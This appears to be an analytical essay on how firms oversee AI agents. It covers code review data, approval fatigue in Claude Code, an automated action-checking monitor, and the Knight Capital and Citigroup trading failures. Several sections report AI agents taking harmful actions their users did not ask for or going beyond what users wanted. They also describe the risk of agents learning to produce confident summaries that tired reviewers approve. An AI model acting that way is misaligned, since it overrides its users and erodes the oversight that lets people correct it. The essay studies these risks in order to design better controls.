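Agarwal and colleagues tracked merged requests and found that more than half of those from agents had received no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the normal rate for people's code. Project owners seem to have tried dropping human review and then restored it. But for 40% of agents' requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work, while 22% of people's requests were examined only by their author. Independent review is therefore more common for agents' code than for people's if that developer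 counts as a reviewer, and less common if the agent is treated as a tool and the developer as the author.

Reviewers who get involved have somewhat more to do. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 pull requests from agents by hand, all with at least one human comment. Of the merged requests, 79% showed no back-and-forth over changes, and in 15% a reviewer requested or made corrections. Only 36% of the rejections were clear failures by the agent. Another 31% had causes such as duplicated or abandoned work, and the researchers could find no reason for the remaining third. The rejection rate is therefore a poor measure of the quality of agents'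 code.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that one human step, approval, holds agents back. It compares people's and agents' fixes for slow software in five projects. Someone other than the author approved 53% of people's fixes but only 35% of agents' fixes. Nearly all the agents' fixes were by one agent, Devin. Projects merged 96% of the approved fixes written by people and 95% of those written by agents.

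However, checking is not always the step that holds agents back here. The five projects merged 80% of people's fixes and 41% of agents', and much of that gap arose because people often merged their own work without anyone's approval. At the data company Airbyte, colleagues approved only 17 of 162 human fixes, yet 152 were merged because the people who wrote them did it themselves. In another project, crewAI, the same deletion of code went through under a person's name and stalled under a bot's. So agents often lacked the right to decide, which a firm can grant quickly and without hiring reviewers, though that doesn't mean it should.

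### When agents review as well

The usual reply to the weak-link view is that a step stays slow only until a tool takes it over, and tools have been taking over more of the steps. Figures from Demirer and colleagues give this some support. If watched agents had helped only with writing code, the formula would predict 20% more pull requests and 9% more releases, but the actual increases were 65% and 20%. Unattended agents added more pull requests than commits, as one would expect of tools that open pull requests themselves.

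A tool's effect on releases also depends heavily on which stage of the work it speeds up. By the same formula, a tool that doubled the number of finished pull requests would raise releases by about 25%, while one that wrote unlimited code and did nothing else would raise them by less than 10%. Demirer and colleagues think the gap between code and finished software may narrow for this reason. They cannot tell from their data how far, since the unattended agents could not publish releases and the developers in the sample had all adopted their tools by December 2025.

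Agents have already taken over part of code review. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, followed 207 projects through 1.02 million pull requests, from before the projects used AI reviewers to the period when agents joined in. Review time per thousand lines of code fell from 8.5 days to 6.0 in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 in those that moved quickly to agents. It stayed at a little over five days in projects that had relied heavily on simpler AI reviewers before agents arrived.

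If AI makes code wordier, dividing review time by lines of code overstates the speed-up, because a reviewer who spends the same time on a longer change counts as faster. But in the two groups that sped up, reviews that an agent started were also less likely to take more than two days, so at least some of the speed-up seems real. The comparison is still between projects that chose different tools, and Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the agents caused the difference.

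The researchers found no matching improvement in quality, which they measured through warning signs in the review process, such as a change of more than 500 lines or one reviewer handling at least half of an author's requests. At least one sign appeared in 78% to 94% of reviews that involved AI, depending on the group and how people and AI worked together, compared with 69% to 76% of reviews by people alone. This is weak evidence that the code got worse, because the researchers did not count bugs and most of the difference came from the sign about relying on one reviewer. A project that sends everything to the same AI reviewer will trigger that sign almost automatically.

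People still took part in these reviews, but their step took far less time. Where an agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents usually inspected the code and posted a summary, and a person then added one short comment. In one case the person admitted to being unable to reproduce the bug but called the fix "very reasonable", and the project merged it. Shortening the human step helps a great deal because, by the queue formula, a reviewer who goes from ten cases a day to 20 can take 18 a day and still return each in half a day on average. How useful the shorter review is depends on whether reviewers still notice errors, which researchers have tested in separate experiments.

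Projects could also save people's time for the requests that need it. Dao and colleagues built a model that predicts how much discussion a request will need from its size and the kinds of file it touches. A project that sent people only the fifth of requests with the highest predictions would catch 69% of the most laborious ones before anyone had opened them. The model was less accurate for projects it was not trained on. It also predicts effort rather than risk, and a two-line change that needs no discussion can still do serious damage.

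Demirer sets a different limit in an MIT Sloan article. He advises firms to look for work that takes up too much of people's time and see whether AI can help, which he says it can if the process does not depend on technical or institutional knowledge. A category manager who knows that a supplier always backs down in March is using institutional knowledge, and a good part of the chain's 20 hours of review may depend on such knowledge.

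### Why software may not stand for other work

Agents can probably take over review sooner in software than elsewhere. Much of the checking is already done by automatic tests that run on every change, and a developer can usually undo a bad commit. A supermarket cannot test a price before customers see it, and it cannot easily recover the money lost to a pricing mistake. Accounting has rules about who must sign what. If people still limit the pace even in software, they are likely to do so for longer in these jobs.

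Other differences have the opposite effect. Nearly all this evidence comes from public projects, where many reviewers are volunteers and nobody can order them to clear the backlog. A firm can assign a second reviewer, pay overtime or set a deadline. It also has less freedom to ignore the queue. An open project can leave an agent's request unanswered indefinitely with little harm, but a firm that ignores its suppliers' invoices will soon lose those suppliers.

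Software developers can always write more programs, so it makes sense to ask how much extra output a faster tool brings. The chain, however, has a fixed number of products to price, so it wants the same price list sooner and based on fresher figures. The elasticity estimated from code is therefore of little use to the chain, which would do better to count the days its proposals spend waiting for managers. In the imaginary round, agents could remove most of the first 11 days, but the day of managers' meetings and the two nights of changing labels would remain.

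## The view that human review survives in name only

The managers' day of meetings may also shrink without anyone deciding to shorten it. Each of the supermarket chain's eight category managers has an hour and a half for the price list. That leaves nearly two minutes per proposal on a list of 50, but only 11 seconds on a list of 500. The managers would still approve every price, but mostly by accepting whatever the agents had put in front of them. Some researchers expect the same of human approval in general, with the manager keeping formal authority (the right to decide) while the agent gains real authority (effective control over the decision). *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways groups of agents can fail.

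The worry here is about firms that keep human review as a formal step but no longer check the agents' work. Software projects that merge agents' code with no recorded review are a different case, because they have dropped the step openly.

### Why a busy manager approves proposals unread

The theory behind this view is older than AI agents. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) describe a superior and a subordinate who can carry out one of several projects, which at first all look alike to both. One project would earn the superior the most, a sum B. One would suit the subordinate best, perhaps because it helps their career or takes less work, and this may be the same project. Some projects are bad enough that neither would choose a project at random.

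Both then try to learn which project is which. The subordinate succeeds with probability e and the superior with probability E. Either can raise the chance by working harder, at a rising cost. A subordinate who succeeds proposes their own favourite. A superior who has also succeeded can ignore the proposal and choose the project that earns B. A superior who has learned nothing can refuse and earn nothing, or accept and earn αB on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the two people's interests agree. Accepting is better, so the superior signs without knowing whether the proposal is the best one. The superior's expected payoff is:

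E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB − cost of checking

Each unit increase in E, the superior's checking, adds (1 − αe)B, which is the difference in value between knowing the answer and relying on the subordinate. The superior stops when the effort of checking further would outweigh that gain. The superior therefore checks less when the subordinate is more reliable.

Suppose a good price decision is worth $1,000 to the chain, and that understanding a share E of the cases takes 250E² dollars' worth of a category manager's time, so the marginal cost of checking is 500E. An analyst has something to propose in 80% of cases, and 90% of the proposals are right for the chain. Checking is then worth (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) × $1,000 = $280, so the manager studies 280/500, or 56%, of the cases. An AI agent that always has a proposal and is also right 90% of the time reduces the value of checking to $100, and the manager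 studies 20%. If the manager has to cover five such product groups, each with its own agent, the marginal cost depends on the total time spent on all five, and the share studied in each group falls to 4%.

| | Analyst, one group | AI agent, one group | AI agents, five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of checking | $280 | $100 | $100 |
| Cases the manager studies | 56% | 20% | 4% |
| Cases the preparer in effect decides | 35% | 80% | 96% |

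This manager isn't being lazy. Studying 20% of the cases in all five groups, instead of 4%, would earn the chain $80 more but take up $240 more of the manager's time, so telling the manager to be more careful would make things worse.

The result assumes that a bad proposal at worst earns nothing. If one proposal in ten lost $10,000, approving proposals unread would lose an average of $100 each (0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $10,000), and the manager would do better to refuse them all unread. Aghion and Tirole similarly note in a footnote that a superior who fears a ruinous project can withhold approval until the subordinate shows that the proposed project isn't the ruinous one.

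Aghion and Tirole's theory also gives a reason to tolerate unread approval, but it doesn't apply to AI agents. A human subordinate who expects to be overruled stops looking for good projects, so staff show more initiative when their superior is too busy to interfere. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm does best when it gives superiors more subordinates than they can comfortably supervise. An AI agent doesn't put in less effort because a manager overrules it, so the only gain from approving its work unread is the time the manager saves.

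Deadlines also weaken review. In another version of the model, the superior can investigate only after the proposal arrives, and the project loses its value after a certain date. The less time is left, the sooner the superior stops investigating and approves the proposal. If a rival starts a weekend sale on Saturday morning, a category manager who takes until Saturday evening to check the proposed response has lost half the weekend's sales.

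The superior in the model bears the full cost of a bad decision, whereas a category manager bears only part of it, because the chain loses the money. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models a worker whose private costs differ from the employer's, and finds that even a rational worker can delegate more and check less than the employer would want. Very small differences in the ability to check can also lead to sharply different behaviour, so of two managers with almost equal skill, one might check carefully and the other hardly at all.

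### What people catch when an agent asks permission

Programmers ran into this problem before managers did. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly have to click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

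An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measured how much human reviewers miss. The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

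Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. An automated check, in which a separate AI model judges each action before it happens, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. The automated check did equally well throughout.

Fatigue explains only part of the testers' failure to stop dangerous commands. Even early in a session, about five in six let the command through, so rest breaks alone would probably not have raised the share who stopped it much above 17%. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different people, who may have differed in other ways.

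The testers would have added little to the automated check. They refused six of the 116 commands it missed, which would have raised the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their successes had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16. People and software seem to have found many of the same commands hard to recognise. A manager in a firm who saw only what the software had passed might get fewer requests and look at each more closely, which the experiment did not test.

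Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was making the automated check the default on several plans. That change lets agents work for longer without stopping. The testers also didn't know the code. Developers would have had more reason to read a request that put their own database at risk, and some testers may have guessed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. The same article also compares sessions from real work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users had chosen their own settings, and an AI model graded the harm.

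The automated check also misses problems. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Outside the experiment, users approve 97% of requests for single actions. This could reflect inattention, but a perfectly careful person would do the same if 97% of requests were harmless. Aghion and Tirole warn that how often superiors overrule subordinates is a similarly misleading measure of real authority, because subordinates do not propose what they expect superiors to refuse. It is more telling that many users turn the requests off. By June 2026, 62% had at some point used the setting that skips permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

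Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, about 13 times the rate for single actions. Some of those rejections may just be requests for a different approach, and a person can reject a plan without understanding it. Still, users evidently engage more with a plan than with one more command in a long series.

This probably matters more for managers than the 13.6%. A category manager has advantages that the testers lacked, because they know what coffee should cost and will have to explain the month's sales. But a list of 500 price changes is like a series of permission requests. The manager is more likely to argue with a page explaining that the chain will pass on half of a supplier's price increase and hold the price of its own brand, which is closer to a plan.

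### Managers who check an "AI employee"

Wiles, a researcher at Boston University, and colleagues at the research arm of Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). About a week later, 857 of them took part in an experiment, and the researchers analysed the 813 who passed an attention check.

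Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. HR managers all got the same job descriptions, and finance managers all got the same budget documents. The researchers randomly varied what they told managers about who had written the drafts. One group read that they had used an AI tool. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an "AI employee" that had reported to them for six months and appeared on the organisational chart. A third read that the drafts came from Alex, a recent human hire.

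Across the whole sample, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. It did make a significant difference among the 23% of surveyed managers who said their firm listed AI agents on its charts. The table shows approximate results for that group.

| | Drafts from an "AI tool" | Drafts from an "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 37% | 30% |
| Accuracy score (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
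| Asked for extra review at a possible cost | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

Managers' accuracy fell by 16%, on a score that combines the share of errors they found with the share of their flags that were correct. Requests for extra review rose by 44%. Accuracy did not fall by a comparable amount when the author was described as a person.

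Interviewed for HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compared the practice to naming a spreadsheet. Someone who makes a mistake in a spreadsheet blames themselves, but if they call it Steve, they may start to believe that Steve made the mistake. Wiles summed up the managers' attitude as "it's already not my job". Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that one manager's organisation had an agent named Kevin, and people there responded to errors by asking why Kevin had made them.

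The subgroup result is less secure than it looks in the headlines. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to the group, that is about 190 people, or some 60 for each label. The shifts in felt responsibility differed from those among other managers only at the looser 10% significance level. The public part of the trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard et al., 2026), doesn't mention organisational charts, although the full analysis plan is not public. Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that firm size, industry or the managers' own use of AI explained the pattern. A summary of *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues) presents similar figures as the findings of a study of more than 1,200 managers, without mentioning the subgroup.

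The requests for extra review can also be read more favourably. The researchers rewarded people for asking if they had found fewer than half of the errors and penalised them for asking otherwise. Most managers had found fewer than half, so asking was often the right decision. By the researchers' measure, the "AI employee" label made managers in the subgroup more likely to ask when they should and to refrain when they should not. Part of that improvement is automatic, since people who find fewer errors have more reason to ask. In a firm, the extra review would still take someone's time. If a second reviewer can handle ten cases a day and their daily intake rises by 44%, from five to about seven, they would take nearly twice as long to return each one.

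The study's most useful finding for this argument is that, across all firms, managers who believed they were checking an AI tool's output found 41% of the planted errors. They had four minutes per document and nobody's budget depended on the result, so managers may do better in ordinary work. But they were experienced, reviewed such documents at least once a quarter, and knew they were supposed to review these. A firm that relies on one manager's signature to stop errors should expect many to get through.

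### Whether supervision wears down the supervisor

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the most pessimistic case, with the slogan "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society. They start from an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more of a job a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the worse prepared the operator is for the rare moment when it fails.

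According to Mitchell and colleagues, agents make this worse because the same person has to use the agent for their own work and guard against its mistakes. The material is long, arrives quickly and often has no single correct answer to check against. People are also prone to automation bias, accepting a machine's suggestion without enough checking, and to anchoring, in which seeing the machine's answer first pulls their own towards it. A category manager who sees "raise to $4.79" will find it hard to judge independently what the coffee should cost.

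Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train agents on them, agents will learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. They present this as a risk and do not show that it has happened. To guard against a related danger, Anthropic designed its automated check to see what the user asked for and what the agent does, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision. A manager who reads the agent's own summary of its proposals doesn't have this protection.

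The evidence that supervisors lose skill is weaker than the slogan suggests. Mitchell and colleagues review research that links sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and poorer judgement. Their examples include early brain recordings that showed reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model, and experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Brain connectivity during essay writing is weak evidence about whether someone can spot a bad price, and the programmers' shortcuts could be sensible ways to save effort as well as signs of decline. A better study would test how well the same managers judge cases unaided before and after a year of approving agents' work.

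Even so, a firm has good reason to expect some loss. The chain's category managers may have learned their trade as pricing analysts, doing the 80 hours of preparation that agents would take over. Mitchell and colleagues warn of firms in which nobody understands the work well enough to oversee it. In the Aghion and Tirole example, a manager who needs twice as long to understand each proposal would check half as many, or 10% of proposals instead of 20%. This loss would come slowly and be hard to see while the agents were doing well.

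Their proposed remedies are intended to make checking possible again. A manager could write down their own estimate before seeing the agent's, approve related changes as one batch, or regularly do the underlying task without AI. Firms could rotate people out of reviewing jobs, separate those who approve a proposal from those who benefit from it, and stop rewarding managers for sheer output. Most of these remedies would use up the time that agents were meant to save. For example, a category manager who independently estimated each of 500 prices would be doing the analysts' old job.

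Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions, often in the middle of a long plan. Data on how people's habits change with experience can help settle this.

### People who watch instead of approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, which suggests they had not simply stopped caring. A turn is one stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a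 question or is interrupted.

Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. If so, experienced users have kept real authority while giving up most formal approvals, the reverse of what the pessimists predict.

The data do not show that users caught the mistakes that mattered. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more corrections however attentive the user is. They still let the agent work without interruption in about nine turns out of ten.

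Another part of the study supports the pessimists. Anthropic examined individual actions by agents that its customers had built. On the simplest tasks, 87% of actions had some human involvement, but on the most complex tasks only 67% did. Anthropic notes that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The agent can make up some of the difference by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. But this lets the agent choose what its supervisor looks at, and Anthropic could not tell whether it stopped at the right moments.

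It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to managers. Half of all Claude Code turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a person who interrupts one is usually sitting at the screen. A category manager with suppliers to see and staff to manage is not watching prices change at that speed. Programmers can also run the code to see whether it works, and Anthropic says that trust may develop more slowly in fields such as law, medicine and finance, where checking the output takes much more effort. Watching is useful only if the person can stop a mistake before it does damage, which in the chain would require a delay between the agent choosing a price and the tills charging it, or a quick way to reverse the price change.

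### Planting errors to see who notices

A firm can test which of these accounts fits its own managers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' output and counting how many the reviewer catches. The chain could slip 20 wrong prices a month into the proposals, such as a six-pack of cola at the price of one can, and then, before the prices reached the tills, remove any that managers had approved. If managers caught eight of the 20, the result would be too uncertain to act on, because the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. After five months and 100 planted errors, a measured rate of 40% would be accurate to within about ten points either way.

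Review times would help to interpret the result. If managers approve ever longer lists in the same hour and a half while their catch rate falls, the approval has become a formality. If the catch rate does not fall, they may have found a faster way to check, such as looking only at the products that bring in most of the sales.

Such tests are a form of surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and a firm could use the scores to judge people's performance instead of improving the review. Once managers know about the planted errors, they may start looking for errors of that kind, so the chain would have to keep changing them. It would also have to decide what to do about a low score. For Claude Code, Anthropic chose to hand most approvals to software, and in October 2026 it announced that it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps.

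## The view that oversight can move from single actions to limits and exceptions

Managers have never checked everything their staff do. Salespeople at the American manufacturer with the yearly pricing season needed approval only for their larger discounts. Firms could supervise AI agents similarly. Instead of approving 500 prices, the supermarket chain's category managers would set limits on price changes, review the few proposals outside them, check a sample of the rest and keep the power to stop the agents. Some firms seem to have started. Based on interviews with experts, Esch, Srećković and Windsperger (2026) report in *Agentic AI* that people who work with such systems mainly supervise or control them.

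The comparison with staff is imperfect. A salesperson who abuses a discount limit may lose the job, and so has a reason to take care when nobody is looking, but an agent has no such reason. Eight copies of one agent may also all make the same mistake, whereas eight category managers will tend to make different ones.

### What each check catches

Suppose the chain's agents make 10,000 price decisions a month and get 101 of them wrong. One agent misreads a pack size and prices a six-pack of cola at $1.50, the price of a single can, instead of $7.50. Another works from last year's delivery charges and sets 100 prices about 2% too low.

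If managers approved every price beforehand, they could in principle stop all 101. But eight category managers with an hour and a half each would have about four seconds per price, which might be enough to notice the cola but is far too little to find an old delivery charge. Approval makes more sense for rare, expensive decisions, such as dropping a supplier, because a manager can study each one properly.

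Nobody has to monitor a limit that another system enforces. The software that loads prices into the tills could reject any price that is below cost or has moved more than 5% in a week. This check would stop the cola price, but most of the 100 low prices would pass. Single actions that stay within a limit can still add up, so their total needs a limit too. An agent that raises a price by 4% every week never breaks the 5% rule, yet after ten weeks the price is 48% higher. An agent that may spend $5,000 on an order can spend $50,000 on ten orders unless the purchasing system caps the day's total.

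The rejected cola price becomes an exception, a case outside the set limits that goes to a person. This saves a lot of time while exceptions are rare. The chain's agents make about 500 decisions each working day. If 1.6% of them break a limit, eight exceptions arrive each day, and a reviewer who can handle ten a day answers each one half a day after it arrives, on average. But exceptions tend to arrive together, for example when commodity prices jump. If a jump pushed 5% of the chain's decisions outside the limits, 25 exceptions would arrive each day and the backlog would grow by 15 a day, at a time when slow answers do the most harm.

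People can also stop reading exceptions, as they stop reading approval requests. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers, fined one firm $1 million over a system that looked for signs of market manipulation. Staff closed most of the system's nearly 150,000 alerts without investigating, often in bulk and on the same day, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Trade Surveillance Failures*.

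A second AI model, like the one that blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, can check things that are hard to write as limits. It could judge whether a price makes sense compared with the prices of similar products. If someone had given it the latest contract, it could also check the delivery charges against the contract.

The last resort is a stop switch with rollback, which halts the agents and restores the previous prices. This limits how long a mistake lasts but does not prevent it, and somebody has to notice the mistake before using the switch. The chain could restore the cola price in minutes, but it could not recover the money it had lost on the packs already sold.

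### What a random sample can find

A random sample gives the best chance of finding the 100 low prices. Each month an analyst could draw 300 of the 10,000 decisions at random and recalculate each price from the invoices. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the chance that all 300 are right is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the analyst has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Wrong decisions in 10,000 | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Errors found on average |
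|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 26% | 0.3 |
| 0.3% | 30 | 59% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 100 | 95% | 3 |
| 5% | 500 | almost 100% | 15 |

At a 1% error rate, the sample of 300 prices finds three errors on average and misses the other 97. The three are still useful, because if they all include last year's delivery charge, somebody can correct the charge and then all 100 wrong prices. The sample will probably miss the cola, which has only a 3% chance of being included.

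For a given error rate, the chance of finding an error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on how many decisions the agents make. Checking 300 decisions would therefore work about as well for 100,000 decisions as for a smaller number, which makes sampling more attractive as agents take on more work. But an analyst who finds no errors in 300 decisions can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%, so there could still be nearly 1,000 errors in 100,000 decisions.

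This calculation holds only if the analyst recognises every error. Managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues found only 41% of planted errors when they believed they were checking an AI tool. If the analyst recognises 40%, the chance of finding at least one falls from 95% to 70%, and it would take 750 checks to bring it back to 95%. Even 300 checks, at four minutes each, would take 20 hours. That is far less than the 667 hours needed to check everything, but more than the 12 hours that the eight category managers now spend on the price list each month.

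Spreading the checks over the month helps, since the analyst would then look at 15 decisions each working day. If a fault suddenly made a quarter of the agents' prices wrong, the analyst would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one of them that day.

### Which decisions need which checks

Firms that want to combine these checks need a way to decide where to use each one. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-by-two matrix, based on interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. It sorts decisions by ambiguity, meaning how clearly the data determine the answer, and by risk, meaning how much harm a wrong decision does and how hard it is to reverse. The main example is One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that had more than 50 AI agents at work in early 2026.

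| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | **Routine:** automate, with a person watching for patterns. *Example: choosing which customers a marketing campaign should reach* | **Consequential:** set limits first, and let people handle exceptions. *Example: upgrading a customer's plan* |
| High ambiguity | **Exploratory:** let people and AI experiment together. *Example: ideas for campaigns* | **Strategic:** people lead, and AI supplies analysis. *Example: balancing demand and capacity in the network* |

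Limits and exceptions matter most for consequential decisions. Leaders at One New Zealand decided that the company must never get a customer's price wrong, and used that rule to work out which customer requests agents could handle alone. Agents now resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in its app. The company tries each new agent on a small group first and makes a named manager responsible for its results.

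The briefing gives no error rates, and One New Zealand approved the material about itself. An agent can "resolve" a question without answering it correctly. The company also had an easier problem than the supermarket chain, because a phone customer's correct price is on record and another system can check the agent's answer against it. There is no such record for the correct price of coffee next week, and a 5% limit is only a rough substitute.

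The matrix has a further weakness when agents make thousands of similar decisions. One wrong coffee price is routine and easily reversed, but the same mistake across 10,000 products could cost the chain its profit for the month. A firm would do better to rate together all the decisions an agent can make before anyone checks them. It would also have to repeat the rating as agents' jobs grow. One New Zealand's marketing teams first had agents draft material and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish. Sebastian and colleagues treat this as a move from low risk to high.

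*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives a more detailed account of what should determine the amount of oversight. It lists features of a task, including how easily someone can verify the result and undo its effects. Sending an email, for example, is harder to undo than drafting one. An agent that deletes a database or makes a trade therefore needs tighter limits on its authority than one that drafts or flags things.

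The most useful proposal from Tomašev and colleagues is to hand over a task only if somebody can check the result precisely. If nobody can, the person or agent delegating it should split it into smaller parts until somebody can check each one. "Price the coffee range well" fails this test, since the chain may not know for months whether the prices were right. "Match the supplier's codes to ours" and "calculate the new margin" pass it. Both sides should also agree before work starts how often the agent will report and who may inspect its data. For uncertain work, Tomašev and colleagues prefer to bring in people when problems arise rather than at fixed checkpoints.

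No experiment has tested this design. The hard part of pricing, judging what customers will pay, also remains uncheckable however finely the work is split. And parts that each pass their own test can still fail together, as stock traders have found.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock trading firms have tested limits and exceptions for longer than most businesses. Trading software sends orders far faster than anyone could approve them, so brokers have to rely on other controls. Most of this software follows fixed rules and isn't an AI agent, but supervisors of both have the same problem.

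Since 2011, American brokers with direct access to the exchanges have had to follow the market access rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls to reject any order that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others. The broker must keep the financial limits under its own "direct and exclusive control", even when a customer's software sends the orders. It must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The rule gives no figures for the limits, which need only be "appropriate".

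Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, had been subject to the rule for a year when it lost more than $460 million in a morning. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, reconstructed the events in the order that settled the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

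In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician missed one server, and no second person checked. Power Peg had originally counted how much of a customer's order was filled and stopped sending orders once it was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the code that did the counting and didn't test Power Peg again.

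On 1 August, customers' orders with the reused switch on reached the eighth server. The old code kept sending orders without stopping, and turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

Nearly every kind of check in the supermarket example either failed or was missing:

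- Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Nobody had designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
- The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders.
- Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen. The screen didn't show the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.
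- Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so engineers looked for the cause while the orders continued.
- In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

A working limit would have greatly reduced the loss, without needing to refer to Power Peg or to servers. If the unwanted positions, about $6.65 billion in all, had built up at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in under a second. At that rate, even a limit of $100 million would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds, with a loss of roughly $7 million if losses grew in proportion to the positions.

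Stopping the system would have helped Knight at any point, but rolling back to an earlier version made things worse because that version contained the fault. A firm that plans to roll an agent back needs to know that the old version still works with everything that has changed since.

Knight had also reviewed its controls, as the rule required, and staff had concluded that the controls complied. The staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, but had not asked what would happen if the order router itself went wrong.

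### Limits since Knight

Nobody can count the disasters that the market access rule has prevented, because a rejected order causes no loss and rarely makes the news. The public record therefore consists mostly of failures, which makes limits look less effective than they are. One large British case shows limits both working and failing.

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion, according to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and the rest went to a program designed to sell it gradually over the day. The trader noticed the error and cancelled the order after about 15 minutes. By then the program had sold $1.4 billion, 24 times the intended amount, and several European share indices had briefly fallen.

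The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the controls stopped only part of the order. The firm had "hard" blocks, which a trader could not override, and "soft" ones, which a trader could. The order set off 711 alerts, including 65 hard blocks. All the alerts appeared in a single pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens, and the trader could dismiss the soft ones without scrolling down. The London desk had no hard block on the total value of an order, although the equivalent desk in New York did. The firm's hard limit for a single stock was $2 billion, and it later cut this to $250 million.

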